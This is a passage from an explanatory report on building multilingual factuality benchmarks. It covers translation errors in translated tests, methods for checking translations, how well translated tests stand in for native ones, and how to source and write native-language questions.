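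In Latvian, another medium-resource language, human correction made a little more difference. Etori and colleagues translated 112 MMLU questions with a free online service and had a fluent speaker correct the result. Six models averaged 71.3% on the raw translation, 74.3% on the corrected one and 83.6% in English. The 3-point improvement wasn't statistically significant, but 112 questions are too few to detect a difference of that size reliably, and five of the six models improved. If the 3-point estimate is right, poor translation accounts for about a quarter of the 12-point gap between English and uncorrected Latvian. *MultiLoKo* (2025) is consistent with this, as no model did better on average with machine translation than with human translation.

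Better systems presumably narrow this difference. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes an automated translation method for eight languages, including Estonian and Ukrainian, and reports that models generally scored higher on its translations than on older ones. A professional Bulgarian translation of one test, WinoGrande, still gave better results. But higher scores alone are weak evidence of a better translation, because translationese may raise them too.

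For their Icelandic audit, Ingimundarson and colleagues sampled a tenth of each test, or 250 items from the largest ones. Three of the researchers labelled every sampled item as valid, flawed or severely flawed. In the machine-translated tests, they found no valid items among 250 from HellaSwag, which asks models to choose the most plausible ending to a short text, and fewer than 10% valid among 28 from MMLU. They found no severely flawed items in the sample from WinoGrande, which human translators had translated and adapted to Iceland.

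Icelandic has two machine translations of ARC, both produced by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that did so well with TruthfulQA in Basque. The raters judged 55% of the sampled items valid in the version used by Miðeind, an Icelandic language technology company, and 20% in the version used by EuroEval, a European project that ranks models. The translation model is therefore a poor guide to a test's quality. The label "human translation" doesn't guarantee quality either. Belebele's makers say that their translators worked without machine translation, but Ingimundarson and colleagues doubt it, because the Icelandic version translates Turkey, the country, as the bird, a mistake no fluent speaker would make.

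The audit has weaknesses. The raters knew which tests were machine-translated, and they agreed poorly with one another on some of them, including MMLU and EuroEval's version of ARC. A spelling mistake was enough to make an item "flawed". The audit also didn't measure how the faults affected models' scores. Its findings are therefore compatible with the small differences in Basque and Latvian, because an item can be embarrassing to a native speaker and still be clear enough for a model to answer.

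### Languages with weaker translation

*HealMed* (2026) compares 14 models' results, including those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, on medical questions before and after experts reviewed the translations. The results differed most in the lower-resource languages.

An older study shows how bad even human translations can be. In *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning*, Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024) examined XNLI, a 2018 test in English and 14 other languages. The model must decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. XNLI doesn't test factuality, but it has the same weakness, because its makers kept the English labels and assumed that professional translation had preserved the meaning.

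Agrawal and colleagues asked native speakers to label 200 items from scratch in each of three languages. The new labels matched the original ones for 90.5% of the English items, 66.5% of the Hindi ones and 60% of the Urdu ones. One Urdu translation had turned "a pretty scary day" into a beautiful day. When the native speakers labelled Google's machine translations instead, the match rose to 80% in Hindi and 71% in Urdu.

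These errors made a model from 2020 look much worse at Swahili and Urdu than it was. Agrawal and colleagues found a difference of about 11 points between the model's scores on human and machine translations in both languages, compared with 2 to 3 points in Spanish and French. They had the machine translations translated back into English before testing, so part of that difference may come from the model working in English. In their results without that extra step, the model scored 7.8 points higher on machine translations than on professional ones in Urdu, 4.6 points higher in Swahili, and 1.8 points higher in French.

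For the smallest languages, there may be no machine translation to compare with. Etori and colleagues also wanted to test Giriama, a Kenyan language with about 700,000 speakers, but translation systems repeatedly misidentified it as Swahili. One native speaker translated the 112 questions and coordinated the work. The models averaged 47.6%, 36 points below English. The models are surely weak in Giriama, but without an independent check of the translation, nobody can say how much of the gap is due to the models.

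Bayes and colleagues were more careful with Uhura. They recruited professional translators through Masakhane, a network of researchers on African languages. Translators could skip or flag a question, and a coordinator for each language reviewed the results. One flagged question was whether Africa is "the country with the most poverty". The Yorùbá version of TruthfulQA has all 817 questions and the Zulu version has 786, so a fair comparison of the two languages should use only the questions that both versions contain. OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, scored 82.5% on TruthfulQA in English and 65.3% in Yorùbá. Bayes and colleagues acknowledge that translation errors may explain part of such differences, but they don't estimate how much.

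### A checking procedure

A team can prevent many errors by writing down its rules before anyone translates. The rules should cover names, units, calendars, acronyms and proverbs, and let translators reject a question, as in Uhura. If a language model drafts the translations, it should preferably not be one of the models being tested. Etori and colleagues raise the possibility that a model understands its own translations more easily than those of other models.

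The next step is to have a second translator work from the English without seeing the first version, since someone who only reads through the first translation is likely to accept whatever sounds plausible. This doubles the cost, but translating even a hundred questions twice is enough to find out which kinds of question cause trouble. If the two versions differ in meaning, a third speaker of the language can resolve the difference.

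Back-translation means translating the Hausa or Icelandic text back into English and comparing it with the original. It is cheap, and people who don't speak the language can do the comparison. It works well for checking numbers, names and missing words, but it has serious limitations. When the country Turkey is mistranslated as *kalkúnn*, the bird, it comes back as "turkey", and only the lowercase letter shows the error. Translation systems also tend to correct bad wording. One Icelandic item contains *tvíflagella*, which isn't an Icelandic word, but a system could easily turn it back into the correct English term.

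The table shows which checks would probably reveal some of the errors above.

| Error | Back-translation | Native speaker reads the translation alone | Native speakers try to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasteur becomes Guðmundsson | yes | perhaps | perhaps not |
| Feet become metres | yes | no | yes, if the calculation fails |
| Turkey becomes a bird | hardly | yes | yes |
| *Mkono* means hand or arm | no | perhaps | yes, if their answers differ |
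| Invented scientific word | no | yes | probably |
| Columbus rhyme disappears | no | perhaps | yes, because they have to guess |

Language models can help look for errors, but a clean report from one isn't enough to show that there are none. Thellmann and colleagues compared the errors that GPT-5.2 and professional translators marked in 225 items across nine languages. The model found 44% of the passages that the professionals had marked. This measure is strict, because the model got no credit for noticing a problem but marking the wrong words. Only one professional checked each language, so some of the disagreement may be due to the professional's mistakes. Newer models may well do better.

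After the corrections, native speakers should review a random sample alongside the English. They need at least two labels, "broken" for faults that could change the answer and "clumsy". The Icelandic raters later regretted not having finer labels. It also helps if reviewers don't know whether a person or a machine translated each item.

The sample has to be reasonably large. If reviewers find 20 broken items among 200, the estimated rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 15%. Broken items would then lower the score of the model that can answer 40% of the questions by 3 to 6 points. With 5 broken items among 50, the estimate is still 10%, but the interval is about 4% to 21%, and the loss could be from 2 to almost 9 points. If the model scores 5 points lower in Hausa than in English, reviewers can't tell from the smaller sample whether the language has any effect.

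The most convincing check is to have people answer the questions. Aula-Blasco and colleagues gave two outside researchers, one Japanese and one South African, 50 multiple-choice questions in English from VeritasQA, a set of 353 questions meant to be easy to translate. Both chose the right answer 96% of the time. This did not test the translations, but a team can do the same in the target language with people who haven't seen the English version. If the questions are as obscure as SimpleQA's, hardly anyone will know the answers, so the participants can have the source page, and the test is whether they all arrive at the reference answer and nothing else. A second group should answer the same questions in English for comparison. In the XNLI study, nobody could have told how much of the disagreement in Urdu was due to translation and how much to disputable labels without knowing that agreement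 in English was 90.5%.

Finally, the team should publish the error rate, which few test makers do. *MuBench* (2025) comes fairly close, since people rated 2,000 translated samples in each of 15 of its 61 languages. But readers can't work out from average ratings how many items are broken, and fluency ratings can be particularly misleading. MultiWikiQA is a test that a language model wrote from Wikipedia articles. Crowd workers rated its Icelandic questions about 2.7 out of 3 for fluency, but Ingimundarson and colleagues found that fewer than half of the test's sampled items were valid.

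A useful statement would say how many items were reviewed, how many were broken, what kinds of errors they contained and what qualifications the reviewers had. The team can also release the list of broken items and each model's score with and without them, so that readers can see how much the errors affect the scores.

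## When a translated test can stand in for a native one

Suppose a team has translated 500 English questions into Estonian and found hardly any broken ones. Whether the scores are good enough depends on how the team will use them. If it is choosing the best model for an Estonian assistant, the scores only need to rank the models correctly, so it doesn't matter if every model scores 10 points too high. The same error would be misleading if the team wanted to tell users how often a model's answers are correct. A developer deciding which languages to improve needs scores that are comparable across languages, so even a small error is a problem if it favours Estonian over Latvian.

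Proxy validity is how well a translated test's scores can stand in for a native test's. Researchers can measure it by giving the same models both kinds of test. Two careful studies of this kind seem to have conflicting results about rankings, mostly because they compared different things.

### Native and translated questions in 31 languages

*MultiLoKo* is a set of short open questions about local matters, which Dieuwke Hupkes and Nikolay Bogoychev of Meta published in 2025. They collected the questions in five steps:

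1. Choosing passages. They took the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages in each language from 2016 to 2021 and cut passages of about 3,000 characters from them. Annotators rated each topic from 1 (a local radio station, for example) to 5 (Cristiano Ronaldo), and only topics rated 3 or lower went forward.
2. Writing. Native speakers wrote questions that had one short, lasting answer and required combining information from different parts of the passage. In a pilot, writers in some languages had produced mostly numerical problems, so Hupkes and Bogoychev limited these to 10%.
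3. Reviewing. Native speakers from a different company checked that each question was local, clear and understandable without the passage. They corrected small faults themselves.
4. Answering. Two more people answered each question with the passage in front of them and then saw the reference answer. If either of them thought it was wrong, or had read the question differently, the question was out.
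5. Translating. Human translators and Google Translate each translated the English questions into the other 30 languages, and the questions in those languages into English.

This produced 500 questions for each of 31 languages. Hupkes and Bogoychev keep half of them secret, and their main results come from the other 250 per language, which are public and cover the more popular pages.

Swedish therefore has two tests of the same size and format. Both are in Swedish, but one covers topics that Swedes look up and the other covers topics that English speakers look up. The same rules were used to produce both, so a difference in scores should come mainly from the content, the translation, or one team of writers setting harder questions than the other.

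Hupkes and Bogoychev tested eleven models from 2024 and early 2025. They call the difference between a model's scores on the native and translated questions the locality effect, but they define its sign in two opposite ways. In the running text, a positive value means that the model did better on the translated English questions. In the summary of the metrics and the caption of the main chart, it means that the model did better on the native ones. The caption's definition must be the right one, because Hupkes and Bogoychev report that the eleven models came in the same order on both sets. Under the other definition, the published averages would put Llama 3.1 405B ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash and move Claude 3.5 Sonnet up two places.

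Subtracting the published effect from the native average gives each model's average on the translated questions. These are the top six models:

| Model | Native questions | English questions, human translation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.4% | 34.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, base model | 34.3% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 34.0% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, chat model | 27.7% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base model | 26.9% | 27.2% |
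| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.9% | 26.1% |

The averages are very similar, although the top three are so close that their order could easily have changed by chance. The translated questions worked as well as the native ones for ranking models across many languages.

Machine translation was nearly as good as human translation for ranking the models. It lowered every model's average score by between 0.4 and 5.8 points, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Only three pairs of adjacent models swapped places, and the scores within each pair had not differed significantly to begin with. The effect varied by language, and in Russian, Swedish and Urdu the models scored higher on average with machine translation.

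### Rankings in five Nordic and Baltic languages

*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026), from the group that studied translation errors in 20 European languages, compared translated and native tests. It evaluated 29 models on seven native tests in five languages and on about 2,800 MMLU questions that DeepL had translated into each language. All five are medium-resource languages.

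They measure agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that both tests put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders, with a correction for ties. Twenty-nine models form 406 pairs, so the tests disagree about roughly 22 pairs at a tau of .89 and roughly 100 at a tau of .51.

| Native test | Language | Questions | Content | Needs local or cultural knowledge | Tau with translated MMLU |
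|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov | Swedish | 545 | university entrance and medical licensing exams | 14% | .89 |
| Exam-ET | Estonian | 1,614 | school exams | 45% | .88 |
| INCLUDE | Lithuanian | 534 | academic and professional exams | 69% | .87 |
| NRK-Quiz | Norwegian | 3,600 | a broadcaster's quizzes | 86% | .85 |
| DanishCitizenTest | Danish | 668 | citizenship and residence tests | 95% | .82 |
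| INCLUDE | Estonian | 224 | academic and professional exams | 17% | .72 |
| SwedishFacts | Swedish | 1,292 | Swedish people and events | 98% | .51 |

GPT-5.2 labelled which questions need local or cultural knowledge. Its labels matched the majority of three human annotators on 91% of 500 questions, so the percentages are good enough for a rough comparison.

Translated MMLU agreed best with exams that cover similar subjects. Local content didn't always weaken the agreement, as the Norwegian quizzes show. The low agreement with the Estonian part of INCLUDE may be due to the test's small size, because a test with only 224 questions ranks models less reliably.

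Even a tau of .89 doesn't guarantee that a translated test will identify the best model. Skolprov and Swedish MMLU had the same top five models, but only one model was in the top three on both, the smallest overlap possible. Teams are most likely to be choosing between the strongest models, which are usually the hardest to tell apart.

### Why strong models make tests agree

A more general reason to be cautious about high rank agreement is that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, whatever the tests are about. Ranking children aged four to sixteen by shoe size would similarly give much the same order as ranking them by vocabulary, because both increase with age.

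The wide range of model sizes makes this a serious problem here. The smallest model has 0.4 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the largest has 123 billion. Thellmann and colleagues sorted the models into four size classes, of seven, eight, seven and seven models. Of the 406 possible pairs of models, 315 combine models from different classes. If the model from the larger class always won on two tests, but the tests had nothing else in common and the order within each class was random, they would agree on all 315 of those pairs and on about half of the other 91. Tau would then be about 315/406, or .78.

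Real size classes overlap, so size alone would probably produce less agreement than this calculation gives. The calculation still makes the .82 for the Danish citizenship test look much less impressive, because we can predict without a Danish test that a model with 70 billion parameters will beat one with 0.6 billion.

Thellmann and colleagues therefore asked whether a translated score helps to predict a native score once a model's size and its command of the language are known. For each pairing they fitted two regressions, formulas that predict the native score from other numbers:

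- Baseline: *y* = *a* + *b*₁*s* + *b*₂*r*
- Extended: *y* = *a* + *b*₁*s* + *b*₂*r* + *βx*

Here *y* is the model's score on the native test, *s* is the logarithm of its number of parameters, *r* is its score on the reading test Belebele in the same language, and *x* is its score on translated MMLU. The regressions are nested, meaning that the extended one has all the baseline's terms plus *x*. If adding *x* improves the predictions by more than chance would, translated scores help predict native scores beyond what model size and Swedish reading ability already predict.

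They called the evidence for a pairing robust if it passed three checks. The improvement had to be statistically significant, the 95% confidence interval for *β* had to exclude zero, and *β* had to stay positive and significant when they left out any one of the 17 model families. They called the evidence marginal if the improvement was significant but at least one of the other checks failed, and null if the improvement was not significant and the interval included zero.

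*R*², the share of the variation in native scores that a regression explains, measures how good the predictions are. The fourth column below shows the share of the baseline's unexplained variation that translated MMLU explains.

| Native test | *R*², baseline | *R*², extended | Share of the remainder | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov | .856 | .984 | 89% | robust |
| INCLUDE, Lithuanian | .890 | .965 | 69% | robust |
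| NRK-Quiz | .934 | .975 | 62% | robust |
| Exam-ET | .954 | .979 | 53% | robust |
| INCLUDE, Estonian | .818 | .877 | 32% | marginal |
| DanishCitizenTest | .951 | .960 | 18% | marginal |
| SwedishFacts | .353 | .388 | 5% | null |

The association is robust in four of the seven pairings, marginal in two and null in one. For models of the same size and reading ability, each additional point on translated MMLU was associated with about 1.06 more points on Skolprov, but only 0.14 more on SwedishFacts (interval −0.10 to 0.33).

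Belebele is itself a translated test, so the baseline already includes one. Belebele and size together account for 95% of the variation on the Danish citizenship test. "Marginal" therefore means that a second translated test added little to the first, and a team with only translated tests could still have predicted the Danish scores very well. The team could not have predicted SwedishFacts scores as well, because size and Belebele account for barely a third of the variation on that test.

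The null result doesn't rule out a relationship, because twenty-nine models are few for a regression with three predictors. When Thellmann and colleagues added each model's English MMLU score to the baseline, the interval for SwedishFacts moved just above zero, but the improvement still wasn't significant (*p* = .092). They describe this as weak, mixed evidence, which seems right.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

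In *MultiLoKo*, switching from native to translated questions did not change the ranking of the models. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Swedish MMLU and SwedishFacts ranked a quarter of the model pairs differently. The results probably differ mainly because the *MultiLoKo* ranking is based on averages over all the languages. A model that gains 10 points in one language and loses 10 in another keeps the same average. Hupkes and Bogoychev don't report whether the ranking held within Swedish or Khmer, and with the top three models less than half a point apart, it would be surprising if it had held in every language.

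The tests also differ in format. Both sets in *MultiLoKo* consist of short open questions on popular Wikipedia topics. SwedishFacts also has open questions, but MMLU is multiple-choice and covers academic subjects. SwedishFacts is the only one of the seven native tests with open questions, so Thellmann and colleagues can't tell whether the low agreement comes from the Swedish content or the format. They think the content is the more likely cause, because translated MMLU also added little for the Danish citizenship test, which is multiple-choice.

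Answer format may also have made the rankings in *MultiLoKo* look more stable than they are. A reply counted as correct only if it matched a reference answer word for word after some cleanup. Chat models often added extra words, which is one reason the base version of Qwen2.5 72B scored 19.7% and its chat version 2.5%. A wordy model scores poorly on both native and translated questions, so it ranks low on both regardless of its factual accuracy.

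The choice of models also matters. The eleven in *MultiLoKo* were large general-purpose models, while the 29 included several that European teams had built for European languages. Such models may well have more local knowledge than their MMLU scores indicate.

Good evidence for this comes from Estonian, although it doesn't involve a translated test. In *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark*, Lillepalu and Alumäe (2025) tested 26 chat models on two native multiple-choice tests, one made up of school exams (Exam-ET) and the other of 800 questions from an Estonian trivia board game.

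| Model | Exams | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.7% | 88.9% |
| GPT-4o | 90.0% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.0% | 63.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.6% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained further on Estonian | 57.5% | 58.6% |

The first three models are practically tied on the exams but up to 25 points apart on trivia. The bottom two swap places, each leading by 16 points on one of the tests. Content alone can change a ranking, without any translation or change of format, so one native test isn't automatically a good stand-in for another. Estonian school exams have a lot in common with MMLU, and a team that cares about Estonian celebrities and islands would learn little more from the exams than from translated MMLU.

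Other researchers have compared test scores with people's preferences between models' answers. Lillepalu and Alumäe quote two such results. In Chinese, native exam scores had a correlation of 0.68 with human judgments, compared with 0.47 to 0.49 for translated tests. In Korean, the correlations were 0.94 for a native test and 0.86 for translated MMLU. Both results favour native tests, but people also prefer answers for reasons other than accuracy. Thellmann and colleagues also object that the analysis behind the Chinese figures did not control for general ability.

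Rankings seem more stable when only the local content changes and the task stays the same. In *Cultivar* (2026), 32 models translated into English both a standard set of texts and a version adapted to local settings. The models ranked in nearly the same order on both, but some models' scores changed more than others'.

### Estimating a model's level in one language

A translated test is a much less reliable guide to a model's accuracy in a particular language. In *MultiLoKo*, the locality effect for GPT-4o ranged from −22 to +14 points, meaning that the model scored 22 points higher on the translated English questions than on the native ones in one language, and 14 points lower in another. The range was −21 to +15 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and −13 to +17 for Llama 3.1 405B.

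Some of these differences are due to chance. With 250 questions and an accuracy of about a third, each score has a standard error of about 3 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 4. Among 30 languages, chance could easily produce a few differences of 8 points, but a difference of 22 points is far too large to be due to chance. The averages are nearly identical because large errors in opposite directions cancel out, so they are no reassurance to a team working on a single language.

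Newer models show how far apart the levels can be even when the ranking stays the same. DeepSeek published these scores for three of its base models:

| Base model | MMMLU, a professional translation of MMLU | *MultiLoKo* |
|---|---|---|
| V3.2 | 87.9% | 38.7% |
| V4 Flash | 88.8% | 42.2% |
| V4 Pro | 90.3% | 51.1% |

After correcting for guessing among four options, the models still score between 84% and 87% on MMMLU. On the native questions, the best model gets about half right and leads the weakest by 12 points. Someone who saw only the MMMLU scores would conclude that the models had almost nothing left to learn and hardly differed. The gap between the two tests isn't purely due to local knowledge, because they also differ in their languages and subjects.

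KoLasSimpleQA allows a comparison with the same question format on both sides. It is a set of short open questions in nine languages, including Serbian, Thai and Vietnamese. In *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) divided the questions into two groups by counting the links from each Wikipedia page to versions in other languages. They took general questions, such as one about the capital of Lombardy, from the pages with the most links, and language-specific questions, such as which Vietnamese city the commune of Đăk Rơ Wa belongs to, from pages with no such links.

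They started with 400 pages of each kind per language. GPT-4o extracted facts from the pages, wrote questions about them and filtered out bad ones. Two native speakers then looked up the answer to each question without seeing the reference answer. They kept a question only if both answers confirmed the reference, which left 1,306 general and 841 language-specific questions.

GPT-4o scored 90.2 on the general questions and 37.6 on the language-specific ones. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.3 and 30.8. These are combined scores of the kind used for SimpleQA Verified, not plain accuracies. Neither group of questions is a translated test, but the general questions resemble what one would contain. If they are a fair substitute, these models would score about 90 on a translated test in languages where they get most of the local questions wrong.

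The ranking also changed. Tau between the two groups, calculated from the published averages for twelve models, is about .7. In Serbian, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 had the same general score, 93.6, but GPT-4o led by 42.5 to 24.2 on local questions. In Chinese, they were less than two points apart on general questions, but DeepSeek-R1 led by 52.4 to 24.0 on local ones. GPT-4o's lead elsewhere may partly reflect bias, because it wrote the questions and graded the answers. Any such bias should have worked against DeepSeek-R1, so the Chinese result is harder to dismiss.

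Jiang and colleagues also had GPT-4o translate the questions into English before the models answered. This helped with general questions in most languages, but models usually answered local ones better in the original language. A team using a translated test could easily conclude that its assistant should translate every question into English first, which would make it worse at local questions.

The method probably exaggerates the difference between global and local knowledge, because it is partly comparing famous facts with obscure ones. A page that exists in only one language is often obscure even to speakers of that language, while the pages with the most links cover some of the best-known things in the world. *MultiLoKo* avoids some of this problem by using popular pages in every language, and its native questions were on average no harder than its translated ones.

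The accuracy a team should report depends on what its users ask. If a share *w* of their questions is local, and the model's accuracy is *G* on general questions and *L* on local ones, its overall accuracy is (1 − *w*)*G* + *wL*. Treating GPT-4o's two scores as accuracies gives 85% if a tenth of the questions are local and 64% if half are. A translated test can estimate *G* reasonably well, but *L* has to be measured with native questions, and *w* has to be estimated from the questions users ask.

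### Choosing which languages to improve

A developer with a limited budget might test a model in 30 languages and work on those with the lowest scores. Translated and native tests would often lead to different choices. For each model, Hupkes and Bogoychev ranked the languages by score on the native questions and again by score on the translated ones. The correlation was 0.54 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.64 for GPT-4o, and ranged from 0.45 to 0.88 over all eleven models. When the models' scores are averaged before ranking, the correlation is 0.78. Replacing human translation with machine translation also changed the order of the languages, though less, with a correlation of 0.88.

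Native tests also have a serious weakness, because their questions differ between languages and nothing ensures that they are equally hard. Tagalog, a language of the Philippines, came second of the 31 languages in *MultiLoKo*, ahead of many with far more text online. Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the Tagalog writers asked easier questions. A developer who trusted the scores would give Tagalog low priority for improvement.

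Asking the native questions in English offers a partial check. Bengali ranked 26th when the questions were in Bengali and 4th when the same questions were in English, which suggests that the questions are fairly easy and the models are weak in Bengali. Hindi rose from 14th to 5th. Tagalog moved by no more than five places, as expected if its questions are easy in any language. But people in the Philippines also publish a great deal in English, so models may have learned the facts from English text, and this check can't be used to distinguish easy questions from well-documented ones.

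Translated tests avoid this problem, but they cover only facts that English speakers look up, and models can perform differently on local facts. For most languages in *MultiLoKo*, models did better on native questions in the original language than on the same questions translated into English. The average advantage was about 6 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3 points for GPT-4o. A test translated from English would not show this advantage, because its questions are about things that models have mostly read about in English.

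Neither kind of test is therefore enough to decide which languages to improve. Native scores are best used to compare models within a language, because every model answers the same questions. They can also fairly be used to compare how evenly models perform across languages. The gap between the best and worst language was 49 points for GPT-4o and 35 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and differences between the languages' questions can't easily explain why GPT-4o's gap is so much larger. But those differences may account for part of each gap, so neither gap shows how much worse the model is in its worst language.

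### Languages with less text

This evidence does not settle whether translated tests can stand in for native ones in Hausa or Yorùbá. The five languages in *Gold vs. Translation* are all European and have good translation systems. Thellmann and colleagues say the pattern may not extend to lower-resource languages. *MultiLoKo* includes Khmer, which has much less text available, but its finding about rankings is based on the average over all languages, in which Khmer has little weight.

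One could argue either way about whether translated and native tests would rank models the same. If only a few models can read a language at all, any test in it will put those models on top. The rankings will then agree, but this is no more informative than finding that large models beat small ones. This may well be true of many languages. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4 when translating through a series of low-resource languages, while the next-best model scored 43.7.

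On the other hand, translations into these languages contain more errors, and errors that affect some models more than others can change how the models rank. Models' strengths may also be less predictable. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) compares systems in Hausa and in Fongbe, a language of Benin, and finds that their rankings differ substantially between the two languages and that no system is best in both. A finding about whether a translated test can stand in for a native one in Hausa might therefore not apply even to another West African language.

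*Marco-Bench-MIF* (2025) provides a little direct evidence from Yorùbá, though it tests instruction following rather than factuality. Models followed 22.1% of prompts correctly when people had adapted the test to Yorùbá and 19.8% when it was machine-translated. In Spanish, they did better on the machine translation, with 64.6% compared with 63.3% on the adapted version. The differences are small, and neither version was a native test.

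A team working on Hausa can check whether a translated test ranks models in the same order as a native one by giving six or eight models both the translated test and about 200 questions written in Hausa. It could include several models of similar strength, since the rankings would match anyway if the models differed widely. With 200 questions, models a few points apart can easily change places by chance, so only larger reversals would count against the translated test. If there are none, the team can keep using the translation to choose between models like those it tested. It will still need the native questions to measure how accurate any of them is about matters in northern Nigeria.

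## Writing questions in the language itself

A team that writes its own Hausa questions can choose what they cover, but it has to find the sources and establish every reference answer itself. Most of the detailed accounts of this work are about high- and medium-resource languages, where sources and question writers are easier to find.

Projects differ enormously in scale. Kunz (2025), in *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge*, describes how two student assistants wrote the 1,292 questions of SwedishFacts. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MSQA*, describe a much larger operation by ByteDance, Nanjing University and others. It produced 1,064 short open questions in five stages:

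1. Sources. The team collected material in each language from encyclopedias, academic papers, official sites, dictionaries, media and forums, and sites about folklore.
2. Writing. Native speakers wrote questions and answers from this material and gave at least one source for each.
3. Verification. Software searched for evidence, a language model looked for ambiguous questions, and three models tried to answer each question.
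4. Quality control. Reviewers checked the wording, the local relevance and the sources, and added one or two independent sources where they could.
5. Final validation. Native speakers went through the surviving questions again, partly to remove anything disrespectful.

MSQA covers English, Chinese, Portuguese, Thai, Russian, Korean, French, Japanese, Malay, Indonesian and Spanish. All of these have more text than Hausa, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Swahili, Hindi, Arabic and Turkish are missing.

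### Finding sources

The choice of sources largely determines which facts a test can include.

| Source | Facts it supplies | Facts it misses | Difficulty in Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Wikipedia | people, places, events | practical matters, topics that interest few editors | many short articles without sources |
| Exams | school and professional subjects, with official answers | celebrities, food, daily life | most Nigerian exams are in English |
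| Official records | laws, boundaries, statistics | anything that no office records | records are mostly in English, and few people know the figures |
| Broadcasters | public figures, sport, recent events | older and technical knowledge | some material exists only as audio |
| User queries | what people want to find out | what they would ask a neighbour instead | many users search in English |
| Community knowledge | customs, crafts, oral history | facts from outside the community | no document to check the answer against |

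SwedishFacts has 1,190 questions about people who had hosted *Sommar i P1*, a radio programme in which artists, athletes, researchers and other public figures talk about their lives. Its other 102 questions are about sports events, and 60 of those questions are about a popular series of long-distance ski, cycling, running and swimming races. The list of hosts is a convenient source because an editor has already judged that these people interest Swedes. The BBC's Hausa service could provide a similar list. But a test made this way has almost nothing about law, geography or food.

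User queries are a better guide to what people need, but they are hard to obtain. *NativQA* (Hasan, Hasanain and colleagues, 2024) approximated them in seven languages. The researchers asked residents of places such as Doha, Delhi and Kathmandu to write 10 to 50 queries on each of 18 topics, as they would type them into a search engine, and had GPT-4 add similar ones. They then entered the queries into Google and collected the questions and answers under "People also ask", a list of related questions other users have searched for. They used these questions as new queries and repeated the process three to seven times. They collected about 155,000 question-answer pairs and kept about 64,000, but the losses were very uneven.

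| Language and place | Pairs collected | Pairs kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, Delhi | 16,328 | 13,319 | 82% |
| Bengali, Dhaka | 13,688 | 9,492 | 69% |
| Turkish, Istanbul | 23,143 | 5,228 | 23% |
| Assamese, Assam | 21,009 | 1,833 | 9% |
| Nepali, Kathmandu | 11,503 | 561 | 5% |

In Assamese and Nepali, Google often returned questions in Hindi or English, which the researchers discarded. A team working in Hausa would probably have the same problem. The answers also average about 35 words, so someone would have to rewrite the pairs as short questions before using them in an easily graded factuality test.

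Companies with their own search engine or assistant can base questions on real queries. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes WikiWebFacts, a Russian test based partly on search queries and partly on encyclopedia articles that often appeared in Yandex's search results. Yandex selected the articles this way to avoid obscure facts. The published examples include questions about a character in Turgenev's *Fathers and Sons*, a magical object in Harry Potter, and the city that gave the jalapeño its name. A test based on what Russians look up therefore partly covers things that people look up everywhere. It is suitable for estimating how often an assistant misinforms Russian users, but it does not measure local knowledge alone.

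Knowledge that isn't online is the hardest to include. Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, argue that SimpleQA's format favours facts from written records. For example, SimpleQA includes a question about the year the Colombian municipality of Sonsón was founded. The official date makes a good reference answer, but the place's earlier history doesn't fit the question. Zahra and colleagues add that this example alone does not prove that SimpleQA systematically excludes oral knowledge.

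When a custom has no written source, a team can use agreement between local people as evidence. BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge whose languages include Hausa, relied on people for both questions and answers. Their agreement score was only 63%, according to Hasan and colleagues. Some of the disagreement presumably reflects real differences between families and towns, so a question may have to name a town or accept several answers. Questions about unwritten customs can show what is missing from models' training data, but they are of little use for comparing models, because no model is likely to have learned a custom that nobody has written down.

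### Recruiting authors

When only a few people write a test, one person's interests can dominate part of it. Zahra and colleagues found 117 questions in SimpleQA about the founding of Colombian municipalities and traced them all to one contributor. SimpleQA has 128 questions about Colombia and only 234 about all the other countries of the Global South combined. A count by country would make Colombia look well covered, although nearly all of its questions are about when a municipality was founded.

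The average workload per author varies widely between native tests. Two people wrote the SwedishFacts questions, nearly 650 each. For *KoSimpleQA* (Ko, Chae and colleagues, 2025), a Korean test modelled on SimpleQA, two crowdsourcing platforms each hired two to four people, who together drafted 1,501 questions. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test of 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including Odia, Punjabi and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). It drew on 261 Indian experts, an average of about nine questions per expert, and they included a chess grandmaster, a Telugu screenwriter and a professor of Bengali history.

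Few teams can afford 261 experts, but limiting each writer's share of the questions costs nothing. If nobody writes more than a tenth of the questions, or more than three about the same source or of the same type, one person's interests can't dominate a Hausa test. The writers should also come from different places, because ten students from Kano would probably write little about Niger, where millions of people speak Hausa.

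Researchers can find question writers for small languages on ordinary freelance sites. *CaLMQA* (2024), a test with long answers in 23 languages, used 29 native speakers from Upwork, one to three per language. Each took a paid comprehension test before writing questions. For languages with suitable community websites, other workers collected questions from those sites for $0.65 to $1.33 per question.

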